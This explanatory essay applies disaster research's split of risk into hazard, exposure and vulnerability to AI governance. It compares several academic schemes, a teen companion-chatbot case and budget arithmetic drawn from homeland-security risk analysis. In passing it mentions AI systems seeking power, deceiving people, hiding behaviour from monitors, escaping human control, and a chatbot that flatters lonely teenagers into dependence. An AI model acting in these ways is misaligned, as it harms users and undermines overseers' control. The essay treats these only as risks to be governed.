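# Splitting AI risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability for governance

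## What do hazard, exposure and vulnerability mean?

Disaster and climate researchers divide a risk into three parts. The hazard is the source of possible harm, the exposure is who and what that harm can reach, and the vulnerability is how badly it would affect them. Harm occurs only when all three are present, so planners who cannot change one part can often still act on another. Several scholars have applied this division to artificial intelligence (AI). Some AI policy proposals aim to stop developers from building or releasing dangerous capabilities, while others aim to prepare software, hospitals and public institutions for a world where those capabilities exist.

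Governments in late 2026 have to choose between such proposals while AI capabilities advance quickly and spread from the companies that first build them to many more users. Money, expert staff and political attention devoted to one part of the risk are unavailable for the others, so it matters whether a government can use the split to decide where to begin.

### A volcano and the people below it

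*AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) uses a volcano to explain hazard, exposure and vulnerability before turning to AI. The hazard is the eruption, including its lava and fast-moving clouds of hot gas and ash. The size of the hazard depends on how often, how violently and for how long the volcano erupts. The exposure is the number of people, buildings, roads and other assets within reach of the eruption. The vulnerability depends on whether those people have shelters, emergency food and water, and a workable evacuation plan.

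If any one of these is missing, there is no risk. An eruption on an uninhabited island with nothing of value on it endangers nobody, and a crowded, badly prepared town beside an extinct volcano is in no danger from lava. PreventionWeb's *Exposure*, a page on a United Nations (UN) information site about disasters, states the first case as a general rule that there is no risk without exposure. Elsewhere PreventionWeb describes disaster risk as the product of the three parts, so the risk is zero if any part is zero.

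A person can be exposed to a hazard without being vulnerable to it. *Determinants of Risk* (Cardona, van Aalst and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of someone who lives on a floodplain but has the means to alter the house and their own habits enough to avoid loss. A town under a volcano might come close to zero vulnerability if everyone could leave in time and insurance covered the remaining losses, but preparation usually reduces vulnerability without eliminating it. Disaster planners call the risk that remains after effective measures residual risk, and they keep emergency services because of it.

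The split is useful because each part has its own remedies. A local government cannot stop a volcano from erupting, but it can refuse building permits near the crater, which lowers exposure, or build shelters and rehearse an evacuation, which lowers vulnerability. Zanotti and colleagues point out that technological hazards, unlike eruptions, can be removed at the source, as when several countries banned asbestos. They add that this can be hard even when people create the hazard, as attempts to cap carbon dioxide emissions show.

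That difference affects how much of the disaster literature applies to AI. Cardona and colleagues conclude that disaster management has to work mainly on exposure and vulnerability, partly because policy can often change these two but not the hazard. This advice is sound for volcanoes, but applying it to a hazard that companies build on purpose would require a new argument.

### Probability and severity

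Most technical definitions of risk combine the probability of an unwanted event with the size of its consequences, without mentioning hazard, exposure or vulnerability. On this view, a huge but very unlikely eruption may be a smaller risk than a moderate one that is much more likely. Article 3(2) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, likewise defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

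The split is compatible with this definition. Zanotti and colleagues explicitly keep the probability-and-severity definition and break particular risks down further, so that people can see where to intervene. They argue that the AI Act's definition alone gives too little help with assessing and reducing a risk.

An invented example shows what the extra step adds. Suppose two towns lie below the same volcano, which has a 1 in 100 chance of erupting in any year. The first has 1,000 residents and no evacuation plan, and an eruption would kill half of them. The second has 50,000 residents and a well-rehearsed plan, and an eruption would kill 1% of them. An eruption would kill 500 people in either town, so an official who multiplies probability by severity gives both the same score, five expected deaths a year. But the first town needs an evacuation plan, while the second already has one and might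 do better to stop building houses on the slope.

Hazard corresponds only roughly to probability, and exposure and vulnerability only roughly to severity. A hazard has a strength as well as a frequency, and vulnerability affects whether any harm occurs as well as how much. For example, a fall of ash that a strong roof would withstand can collapse a weak one.

### The current official wording

The definitions that most people cite come from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), whose terminology the UN General Assembly adopted in February 2017, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Their definitions agree on the main idea but differ in ways that matter when the hazard is software.

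UNDRR's *Hazard* entry covers any "process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause loss of life", injury, property damage, social and economic disruption or environmental degradation. This includes dam failures, factory explosions and chemical spills as well as earthquakes, but not armed conflict, because other bodies of law deal with it. The list of recognised hazards has grown, and UNDRR's *From heatwaves to cyber threats* (2025) announced a guide to 282 of them, including cyberattacks and pandemics. The IPCC's *Annex I Glossary*, from its Sixth Assessment, defines a hazard as a "natural or human-induced physical event or trend" that may occur and do harm. This definition is narrower than UNDRR's in that "physical" fits a storm better than a computer program, but wider in that "trend" covers harms that build up slowly.

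The two bodies differ more on exposure. UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017) entry covers people, infrastructure, housing and "other tangible human assets located in hazard-prone areas", which suggests assets an analyst could count on a map. The IPCC adds livelihoods, ecosystems and social or cultural assets, in "places and settings that could be adversely affected". Privacy or trust in elections could count as exposed under the IPCC's wording but hardly under UNDRR's.

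Vulnerability, in UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) entry, consists of the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that "increase the susceptibility of an individual, a community, assets or systems" to a hazard. The IPCC defines it as "the propensity or predisposition to be adversely affected", including a "lack of capacity to cope and adapt". Neither definition makes vulnerability a fixed trait of a group. Cardona and colleagues object to calling the elderly or children "vulnerable" without saying what they are vulnerable to, since a population can be vulnerable to hurricanes but not to landslides. They accept that some general conditions, such as poverty and weak social networks, increase vulnerability to almost any hazard. They also observe that a hazard new to an area often reveals existing weaknesses, which means that planners can look for them before it arrives.

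UNDRR's *Capacity* (2017) entry defines capacity as the strengths and resources with which a community or organisation can manage and reduce disaster risk. Coping capacity is the part that people use to get through adverse conditions with the skills and resources they have. UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017) entry includes capacity as a fourth component, describing risk as "a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity". Zanotti and colleagues note that writers usually count capacity within vulnerability, which keeps the list at three but obscures a distinction. Cardona and colleagues report that very vulnerable communities can show high capacity in certain respects, so capacity is not simply the reverse of vulnerability.

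They also separate coping from adapting. Coping normally comes after the event and aims to keep a system going, while adapting normally comes before it and involves reorganisation. Villagers who are good at digging out their houses after each ashfall have coping capacity, but they may have no means of adapting by moving the village.

Resilience overlaps with these concepts. UNDRR's *Resilience* entry describes the ability of a society exposed to hazards to resist and absorb their effects, to adapt and to recover "in a timely and efficient manner". For the IPCC, a resilient system copes with a disturbance by responding or reorganising while keeping its "essential function, identity and structure". Resilience therefore includes preventing some damage as well as repairing it. The IPCC considers resilience good when it preserves the capacity to adapt, learn or transform, so a system that always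 returns to a bad arrangement would not be resilient in a good way.

### How researchers came to look past the hazard

The idea behind the split is old, but it became a research programme only in the 1970s. After the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote to Voltaire that the city's density had contributed to the toll. In *Taking the naturalness out of natural disasters* (1976), Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner argued that disasters owe more to social and economic conditions than to nature. An earthquake is natural, but governments and landlords are partly responsible for the poor housing that collapses in it.

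Meanwhile, UNDRO, then the UN's disaster office, was developing ways for planners to assess vulnerability. Its work included a 1977 study of the Manila area. In July 1979, after six years of research and development, UNDRO brought together scientists and planners who specialised in the major natural hazards to review its methods. Three decades later, Cardona and colleagues cited the meeting's report, *Natural disasters and vulnerability analysis* (1980), among their sources for defining hazard and vulnerability.

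Vulnerability became central to much disaster research during the 1980s, but Cardona and colleagues judge that most risk studies before the 1990s still concentrated on hazards. Engineers had used the word "vulnerability" for the physical resistance of structures, and social scientists widened it to include the conditions in which people live. One influential model from the 1990s traced unsafe local conditions to the national and global distribution of resources and political power.

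Climate researchers used to define vulnerability differently. The IPCC's Fourth Assessment of 2007 defined it as a function of exposure, sensitivity and adaptive capacity, and included the size and rate of the climatic change itself. By that definition, a village would become more vulnerable when the volcano became more active, even if nothing in the village had changed. In the disaster researchers' sense, only the hazard would have grown. Anyone comparing vulnerability scores from before and after the definition changed has to check which sense each score uses, because the older sense includes much of what now counts as hazard and exposure.

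The IPCC adopted the disaster researchers' sense of vulnerability in its 2012 special report on extreme events and kept it in the Fifth Assessment. The IPCC (2014) glossary notes that an entry may differ "in breadth and focus" from its counterpart in the Fourth Assessment. *Determinants of Risk* (Cardona et al., 2012), a chapter of the special report, concludes with high confidence that for the rarest and most intense events, the intensity of the event and the exposure to it explain losses better than vulnerability does. Vulnerability matters more as events become milder and more frequent.

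### Response as a fourth part

Actions taken to reduce a risk can also make it worse. Cardona and colleagues give the example of dykes, which immediately protect the land behind them but also encourage people to settle there, so a later flood may do more damage. Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment*, therefore added response as a fourth determinant of risk, alongside hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment took up the idea in *Impacts, Adaptation and Vulnerability*, which describes climate risk as resulting from the interaction of the original three "and also responses".

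IPCC authors also use "response" in a second sense, which is easy to confuse with this one. *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020) advises them that a response can itself be a source of risk, because it may fail to achieve its aim or do harm elsewhere. For example, an investor may lose money on a climate policy that fails, with no storm or drought involved. The split into hazard, exposure and vulnerability does not generally apply to such risks, according to the paper. It still applies to the dyke, which alters exposure to a flood that was already a danger.

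Reisinger and colleagues also reserve the word "risk" for harms that might happen. More air conditioning is certain to raise electricity demand, so the increase is a trade-off rather than a risk. The same distinction is useful for AI rules, because some of their drawbacks are certain and others are only possible.

### The terms for AI

When scholars apply the split to AI, the hazard is mainly a dangerous capability or behaviour, together with how often and how strongly it acts. A few other terms describe where such capabilities come from and where they go.

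General-purpose AI means models that can do many different tasks, including tasks their makers did not plan for. Zanotti and colleagues single out these systems as hard to analyse, both before and after release. An analyst who does not know what people will use a model for cannot easily list who is exposed. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can lose the label within months without becoming any less capable.

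An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, including its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Others can then run and alter the model without the developer's permission, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies. Open release is one way a capability can diffuse, or spread from its first developer to other developers and users. A capability can also diffuse when a second company independently works out how to build it.

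A capability is dual-use if it serves both attackers and defenders, or both harmful and useful ends. A model that finds flaws in software helps the programmer who wants to repair them and the criminal who wants to break in. Climate scientists have faced a similar problem. Reisinger and colleagues explain that calling a climatic event a hazard already judges its consequences, and that the IPCC's physical scientists adopted a neutral term, "climatic impact-driver", for changes that may do harm, good or neither depending on what they affect. AI policy has no settled equivalent for a capability that may appear as a hazard in one analysis and as a means of reducing vulnerability in another.

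## How has the split been applied to AI?

Between 2018 and 2024, four groups of researchers applied the split to AI. One wanted to widen the study of human extinction, another to help safety researchers explain their work, a third to improve European law, and the fourth to diagnose why particular systems are risky. All four kept the terms hazard, exposure and vulnerability, but used them to cover different things.

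### Looking beyond superintelligence

An existential risk is one that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In the chapter *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2024, first published in 2018), Liu, Lauta and Maas argue that people who study such risks focus too much on hazards, searching for a single event big enough to end civilisation and neglecting the weaknesses that could let a much smaller event do the same.

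Their definitions differ a little from those of disaster planners. They write that "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die". They define exposure as the surface on which the two meet, which is broader and vaguer than a list of the people and buildings within the hazard's reach.

AI is one of Liu and colleagues' main examples. Most of the AI research they discuss concerned a future superintelligence whose goals conflict with human interests, and they consider that research necessary but incomplete. AI-enhanced surveillance, for instance, could help governments stop someone from engineering a pandemic. It could also help a totalitarian regime decide whom to repress, and it could upset nuclear deterrence by revealing weapons a country had hidden. Job losses and automated propaganda might leave the public so distrustful that governments pass rushed laws and stop cooperating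 against other dangers, even though neither would be a catastrophe in itself.

To find such weaknesses, they sort vulnerabilities by origin:

- Ontological vulnerability comes from simply being human, for example from needing food and air. They give no AI example, but one might be that people need sleep and think at a fixed speed, while software can run all night and on more machines.
- Passive vulnerability comes from a failure to act. Their example is a public that laughs off warnings about disaster because of "Terminator headlines".
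- Active vulnerability comes from careless action. Spectre and Meltdown, two security flaws in Intel chips, spread this way because so many of the world's computers used the same parts.
- Intentional vulnerability is a weakness that someone creates or keeps on purpose, as when an intelligence service stays quiet about a software flaw so that it can attack rivals through it.

The last three of these four origins match the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention, so the list suggests what kind of law might help. Exposure has the same four origins, and AI is classed as an indirect exposure, which results from arrangements society made for other purposes.

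The scheme is better at uncovering neglected weaknesses than at classifying AI. It lists misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers would reject, as an intentional vulnerability, although hardly any developer wants to build it. It lists AI in general as an indirect exposure, but elsewhere the chapter includes AI among the technologies that pose existential hazards. An official who asked which part of the risk to reduce would get three answers. Liu and colleagues also concede that a few hazards are so large that only managing the hazard itself would help, such as a physics experiment that made the region around Earth uninhabitable.

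### A formula for safety researchers

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, wrote for people who build and test AI systems. They wanted researchers to be able to explain how a technical project might reduce the risk of catastrophe, and they offered this formula:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hazard here means how severe and how common the source of danger is. The formula is notional, and its multiplication signs indicate only that the parts interact.

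They then match areas of AI safety research to the three parts. Alignment research tries to rid AI systems of dangerous goals and habits, such as seeking power or deceiving people, so it reduces the hazard. Monitoring research helps operators notice misuse and hidden behaviour, which they count as reducing exposure. Robustness research helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations, which reduces vulnerability. What they call systemic safety research deals with the surroundings of AI, including malicious users and poor decisions by institutions, and can reduce all three.

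This changes who counts as vulnerable. In a flood, it is the residents, but robustness research mainly protects an AI system and whoever depends on it. Where monitoring belongs in the split is also debatable. An alarm doesn't reduce anyone's exposure to a hazard unless someone acts on it, and Liu and colleagues list the lack of a warning system for supervolcanoes as a vulnerability.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also extend the formula, dividing the result by the "ability to cope". If people lost control of a powerful AI system, they might have no ability to cope, and the risk would then be limitless. Because nobody has a unit for measuring the ability to cope, the division is more useful as a warning than as a calculation.

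They do not expect every useful project to fit one part of the formula. Accident investigators have largely given up looking for a single root cause, because disasters in complex systems usually have several causes that reinforce one another. A project that improved a laboratory's attitude to safety, or made safety features cheaper, could prevent many accidents without being aimed at any particular one.

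### Fitting the split to European law

The AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets strict requirements for others, such as AI in hiring. Chatbots generally face only transparency duties, and spam filters face almost none. Working from drafts of the Act, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) object in *AI Risk Assessment* that the level depends mostly on the field where a system is used. Two systems can therefore receive the same treatment even if only one is carefully supervised. They propose assigning the levels to realistic scenarios, so that the same system could have different levels in different circumstances.

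Their method, which comes from climate research, combines the IPCC's three parts with response and lists the "drivers" that make each part larger or smaller. Hazard drivers include biased training data, coding mistakes and a model so opaque that nobody can tell how it reaches its answers. Exposure drivers are mainly the rights and values that the Act protects, but can also be property or the environment. Vulnerability drivers include age, poverty, poor education and the lack of a supervisory body. Response covers safeguards already in place, such as data protection law.

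Drivers can interact in three ways:

- They are aggregate when they arise separately but add up, as when a system for processing asylum claims harms both the right to asylum and the applicants' privacy.
- They are compounding when the combination produces a particular effect, as when unrepresentative data meets a model that has learned the quirks of its data too closely.
- They are cascading when one leads to the next. An AI system that limits access to education may go on to damage equality and then the legitimacy of democracy.

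Novelli and colleagues consider a system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. If the training data is biased and the model is opaque, the two faults compound because nobody can see the bias to correct it. Judges and lawyers who do not understand the system's limits add to the vulnerability by trusting it too much. The hazard and response drivers together determine how likely harm is, while the hazard, exposure and vulnerability drivers determine how severe it would be. The Act defines risk in terms of this likelihood and severity, and a five-by-five grid of the two gives one of the Act's four risk levels.

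There is one more step, because restricting an AI system also has costs. Novelli and colleagues borrow a test of proportionality from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. In simplified form it reads:

Weight = (I × A) / (C × B)

I is how strongly the restriction interferes with the value the system serves, and A is that value's general importance. C is how important it is to protect a competing value in this case, and B is the competing value's general importance. For the reoffending system, the value served is public safety and the competing value is criminal culpability, roughly the principle that people answer only for their own guilt. With illustrative scores of 16 for I and 4 for each of the others, the result is 64 / 16 = 4. Novelli and colleagues treat results from 1 to 4 as proportionate, so the restriction stands.

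A small change in one score can reverse the verdict. Lowering C from 4 to 2, a single step on their scale, doubles the result to 8 and makes the restriction disproportionate. They accept that nobody can fix numerical values for fundamental rights in advance, and they present the numbers as an aid to judgement. The test is still a useful reminder that a ban has to be weighed against lost benefits and against the risks of whatever replaces the banned system.

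The same researchers also applied their method to a conversational language model. The hazards they list are the model's opacity, the size of its dataset, and the poor quality or misuse of its training data. Copyright and privacy are among the exposed values, and users' age, wealth and education affect their vulnerability. One response is to add noise to the training data so that attackers cannot extract personal details. The listed hazards are mostly faults in the model or its data and do not include dangerous capabilities. A model could have few of these faults and still be useful to a criminal, so an agency worried about misuse would have to add capability as a driver.

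Novelli and colleagues admit that detailed scenarios could burden companies and complicate enforcement. They suggest that the European Commission name the main drivers for each field in advance, and they think it is more practical to start with a company's internal risk management than with the official risk levels.

### Why different systems are risky

After their volcano example, Zanotti and colleagues ask which part of the risk causes the most concern in different AI systems. For a system that detects skin cancer, it is the hazard, because a wrong diagnosis can kill. For the recommender systems that choose videos and advertisements on large platforms, it is exposure. Each recommendation may do little harm, but the systems influence practically every user. For robots that keep older people company or help teach autistic children, it is the users' vulnerability. These robots usually work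 with a few people in controlled settings, and their typical mistakes are social ones, such as misreading an emotion.

For general-purpose AI, whose uses are hard to foresee, Zanotti and colleagues recommend acting on several parts of the risk at once. Developers can reduce the hazard by restricting the answers a model gives, and governments can reduce it by restricting the model's use in critical settings. Companies can reduce exposure by introducing a new system to a limited number of users and watching what happens. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days of its release in November 2022, which left little time for that kind of observation.

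They acknowledge that gradual introduction can miss some harms, because these appear only when a large part of society uses a system. A small trial cannot reveal them, and a trial large enough to do so may itself cause damage. In a companion paper, *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) add that hazard, exposure and vulnerability are all hard to estimate for general-purpose systems. For example, criminals can be expected to try to write malicious software with a model, but it is unclear how to estimate how likely this is before wide release.

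### Newer research and the regulators

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies and some companies to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they use it. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) continues the European line of work by proposing that this assessment use hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response, and then balance the rights involved. Ferrigno and colleagues prefer decisions that also state a rule for similar cases, which helps lower courts and legislatures predict later outcomes. Their proposal is still conceptual, and they leave a formal model and working algorithms to future research.

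Others have concentrated on vulnerability. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose assessing whole countries by their vulnerability, their ability to cope with a shock and their ability to adapt over the longer term. They admit that vulnerability and coping overlap. One of the four researchers works at the UK AI Security Institute, but the paper does not represent the institute's official position.

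*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who judged vulnerability to be spread across users, bystanders and nearly every sector of the economy, but held general-purpose AI developers and public authorities mainly responsible for most risks. Similarly, airline passengers suffer from crashes that manufacturers and regulators have to prevent. But aviation has established ways of holding those bodies to account, while the equivalents for AI are new or missing.

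Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used the experts' ratings to look for gaps in policy. They examined how often and how thoroughly 684 US federal documents on AI discuss 14 sectors and 24 risks. The documents gave comparatively little coverage to finance and healthcare, although the experts rated both as highly vulnerable. The study comes close to using the split to set priorities, because it pairs particular risks with the sectors most susceptible to them. But coverage is an imperfect measure of protection, because a bank or hospital may already be subject to strict general rules that never mention AI.

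No regulator appears to have adopted the three-part split for AI as of December 2026. The EU AI Act defines risk by probability and severity, in the same words as ISO/IEC Guide 51, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes as the root of many international safety standards. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues that the Act implicitly puts severity first, because it forbids some effects on rights however unlikely they are. According to *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm Under the EU AI Act*, the United States has so far favoured voluntary guidance, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) offers principles and tools for classifying systems.

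The OECD uses the word "hazard" in a different sense. It defines a serious AI hazard as an event or series of events that "could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident", as quoted in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). That is closer to a near miss than to a dangerous capability. Officials who compare national reports on "AI hazards" would need to check which meaning each country uses.

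### A companion chatbot for teenagers

An invented case shows how much the versions differ in practice. A company offers a chatbot that plays a friend or romantic partner, and many of its users are teenagers. The chatbot flatters users and presses them to keep talking. Some come to depend on it, and it sometimes responds badly when they mention self-harm.

Zanotti and colleagues' reasoning implies that the chatbot has the reach of a recommender system and users as vulnerable as those of a care robot, either of which would be a reason for concern on its own. They would look at who uses the product before looking at how often it gives harmful replies.

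Liu and colleagues designed their categories for threats to civilisation, but the categories also help to assign blame here. Adolescents need company, and no law can change that. If nobody requires age checks, the resulting weakness is passive. The weakness is active if the company lengthened conversations without testing the effect on young users, and intentional if the company knowingly used their loneliness to sell subscriptions. Only the intentional case resembles a practice banned by the AI Act, such as using AI to exploit weaknesses due to age in a way that causes significant harm.

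Hendrycks and Mazeika would focus on the developer's laboratory, where engineers could train the model to stop encouraging dependence, detect conversations that turn dangerous, and make the safeguards harder for users to talk their way around. Parents and counsellors would fall under "ability to cope".

Novelli and colleagues would count the users' health and privacy among the exposed values. Youth and isolation would compound each other, and a cascade could follow if a teenager who relied on the chatbot withdrew from friends who might have noticed a crisis. Novelli and colleagues would also ask what a lonely teenager who benefits from the conversations would lose under a ban.

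The scheme in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) sorts measures instead of parts of the risk. It separates measures that modify AI capabilities from those that help society adapt. Adaptation can inhibit dangerous uses (avoidance), limit the initial harm (defence) or limit its later effects (remedy). The table applies each scheme's definitions to five measures for the chatbot. It omits Liu and colleagues' scheme because those categories describe where weaknesses come from.

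| Measure | Zanotti and colleagues | Hendrycks and Mazeika | Novelli and colleagues | Bernardi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the chatbot to a few adults first | Exposure | Exposure | Response | Capability modification |
| Bar users under 18 | Exposure | Exposure | Response | Avoidance |
| Train the model to refuse romantic role-play | Hazard | Hazard | Response | Capability modification |
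| Scan conversations for signs of crisis and alert a counsellor | Vulnerability | Exposure | Response | Defence |
| Fund counselling in schools | Vulnerability | Ability to cope | Response | Remedy |

Novelli and colleagues count any measure already in place as a response, whatever it does. This helps an assessor separate the original risk from the risk that remains after safeguards. But the label does not show where a measure acts, so an official would also have to record which drivers it reduces.

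### Does the disagreement matter to a regulator?

The dispute over limited release is partly about who the users are. Teenagers who use the chatbot are also its possible victims, so keeping them away from it reduces the number of people it can hurt, which Zanotti and colleagues count as a reduction in exposure. Bernardi and colleagues apply their scheme to cases such as cyberterrorism and election manipulation, in which the dangerous users are attackers. Giving fewer people access to a model that can break into computers reduces how many attackers have that capability, and so how often the hazard occurs, but it leaves hospitals' computers just as exposed.

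A regulator can settle many cases by asking whether a release limit keeps out victims or attackers. Some limits keep out both. For example, restricting an image generator to a few hundred adults protects children from seeing disturbing pictures and keeps the tool from people who would make fake nude images of classmates.

The disagreement about what is exposed is more fundamental. Most versions count people and the things they depend on. Novelli and colleagues include the people directly affected, such as defendants, but focus mostly on rights and values. Ferrigno and colleagues once describe the exposed asset as "the AI system and its applications", which other versions would treat as the source of the hazard. A companion chatbot with 200 teenage users has low exposure if exposure means the number of users, so regulators could leave it for later. But if exposure means the rights at stake,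 a child's privacy is fully exposed from the first user. An agency that protects both public health and individual rights needs to record the number of users and the rights at stake separately, because a single exposure score would hide the difference.

The labels matter little when an official is choosing a single measure, since an age limit protects the same teenagers whether the official files it under exposure or avoidance. They matter more when an agency adds up scores. Novelli and colleagues count the lack of a supervisory body as a vulnerability and human oversight as a response, so a careless assessor could penalise a country twice for the same missing supervisors.

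These differences in definition matter most when an agency uses totals to judge its priorities. Suppose it spends €6 million a year supervising limited releases, €2 million checking that models refuse harmful requests and €2 million on school counselling. Reducing the hazard accounts for 20% of the budget under Zanotti and colleagues' definitions, whereas modifying capabilities accounts for 80% under those of Bernardi and colleagues. Critics could therefore use the same accounts to accuse the agency of neglecting the source of the danger or of focusing on it almost exclusively.

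## What does the risk formula say about where to spend effort?

Hendrycks and Mazeika did not mean the multiplication signs in their formula literally. An agency with a budget to divide may want to take them that way, and the formula then has some definite implications, which an invented example makes easier to see. Suppose criminals with AI tools attack a country's businesses 1,000 times a year. One attack in five reaches a system that is open to it, and each of those causes an average loss of £5 million. The number of attacks is the hazard, the share that reaches an open system is the exposure, and the average loss is the vulnerability:

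Risk = 1,000 × 0.2 × £5 million = £1 billion a year

The government saves £500 million if it halves the number of attacks, the share of attacks that reach a system, or the average loss. Reducing any one of these by a fraction p saves p × £1 billion. The formula therefore gives no reason to start with the hazard rather than the vulnerability, or vice versa.

### What another measure is worth

Once the government has halved one part, halving another saves only £250 million, because only £500 million of losses remain. If two measures cut different parts of a risk R by fractions p and q, the remaining risk is R × (1 − p) × (1 − q). Together they save p × q × R less than the sum of what each would save alone. Economists call such measures substitutes, because having one makes the other less valuable.

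Whether one safeguard is worth buying can depend on how well another works. Suppose attacks cause expected losses of £1 billion a year, and better backups would halve the average loss per attack at a cost of £300 million a year. On their own, the backups would save £500 million a year and be worth buying. If a capability restriction had already halved the number of attacks, the backups would save £250 million, which is less than they cost. But if the restriction has only an even chance of halving the attacks and otherwise does nothing, expected losses are £750 million, and the backups are worth buying because they save £375 million on average. Restrictions therefore justify spending less on defence only to the extent that a government has grounds to expect them to work.

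The same arithmetic affects how much credit agencies can claim. If one agency halves the attacks and another then halves the average loss, the first can report savings of £500 million and the second only £250 million, although each halved the losses it found. Proportional reductions do not depend on the order, so they are a fairer basis for comparison. Priorities should depend on the proportional reduction each pound buys. A £10 million programme that cuts the hazard by 10% saves £10 for every pound spent, while a £4 million programme that cuts vulnerability by 6% saves £15.

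### The formula in homeland security

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security tried to set priorities using several methods based on a very similar formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat corresponds roughly to hazard. Vulnerability here means the chance that defences fail, and consequence means the size of the loss, which depends partly on who and what is exposed.

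The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) traces the formula back to nineteenth-century forecasts of flooding on the Thames. It judged the department's models of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes to be near the state of the art, because historical records and physics support every term. Even mature assessments of this kind are often uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10. For terrorism, the council accepted breaking a risk down into the three parts, but concluded that multiplying them was "not an adequate calculation tool".

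Grants for local security show how an agency can drop part of the formula when it lacks the means to assess it. Congress had told the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to consider threat, vulnerability and consequence. FEMA had neither the staff nor the time to assess every applicant's vulnerability, so it set vulnerability at 1.0 for everyone, which removed it from the calculation. Most of the programmes then gave threat a weight of 20% and consequence 80%. Since consequence depended mainly on population, the National Research Council observed that FEMA was, to a first approximation, using population as a stand-in for risk. An AI agency that could count users but not assess their vulnerability might end up using the number of users in the same way.

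Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, had raised more basic objections. The formula leaves out correlations between its terms. The risks it gives for separate targets cannot be added to get a total, and ranking targets by risk does not show how best to divide a defence budget. The terms are also vague enough that competent assessors can give them different values. Above all, terrorists are intelligent opponents who adapt to what defenders do, and so are many of the people who might misuse AI.

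### Attackers who choose their targets

Suppose criminals attack a bank 100 times a year and its defences fail half the time, so 50 attacks succeed. The bank then improves its defences until they fail 5% of the time. Multiplying 100 by 5% gives 5 successful attacks. But the criminals move their 100 attacks to an insurer whose defences fail 10% of the time, so 10 succeed.

The bank's spending still prevented 40 successful attacks, so switching is not an argument against defence. But the remaining losses are twice the forecast. The money the bank spent on getting from 10% to 5% did not reduce the country's losses, and it would have done more good at the insurer.

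Cox recommends replacing the formula with a model in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible plan, then picks the plan with the best outcome for the defender. Suppose the bank's budget could instead have reduced the failure rate to 8% at both firms. Planners who assume the criminals will stay at the bank would protect only the bank, because they expect 5 successes that way and 8 if the money is shared. If they allow for switching, the expected number rises to 10 for protecting only the bank but stays at 8 for sharing, so they would share the money.

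Attackers may also learn things that defenders do not know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine a terrorist group choosing between plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, and plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one plan or to 200,000 for both. Plan B looks like the obvious choice for the terrorists, so a conventional analysis would have the defender spend everything on defending against B.

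But suppose the terrorists can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case they use it. Otherwise they turn to A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Protecting only against B then saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while protecting against both saves (0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000. An AI model that could test many organisations' software cheaply would give criminals the same kind of advance knowledge, which is a reason to spread defences beyond the targets ranked most likely.

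Brown and Cox were replying to *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010), which had defended expected losses as "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". Ezell and a co-author answered in a letter that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox responded in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot consider knowledge they lack, that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim, and that nobody had shown that the formula does better than chance.

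The counterexamples rule out the formula as a general method for dividing a budget, but they don't show how large its errors usually are. A model of the attacker's best response also has weaknesses, because it depends on guesses about what attackers want and can do.

### Bad years

Averages can mislead even when nobody is reacting to anybody. If attacks are more numerous in the same years that each attack does more damage, the average of the product is higher than the product of the averages:

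E[H × V] = E[H] × E[V] + Cov(H, V)

E means the long-run average. Cov, the covariance, is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls.

Suppose hospitals have quiet years and bad years, equally common. In a quiet year criminals attack them 500 times and the average loss is £2 million. In a bad year there are 1,500 attacks and the average loss is £8 million. One attack in five still reaches an open system. The averages are 1,000 attacks and £5 million, so the formula gives £1 billion, as before. But a quiet year costs £200 million and a bad year £2.4 billion, so the true average is £1.3 billion. The other £300 million comes from the covariance between the number of attacks and the average loss. AI could produce bad years like this if a new capability spread quickly, attracting more criminals before anyone had repaired the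 weaknesses it exposed.

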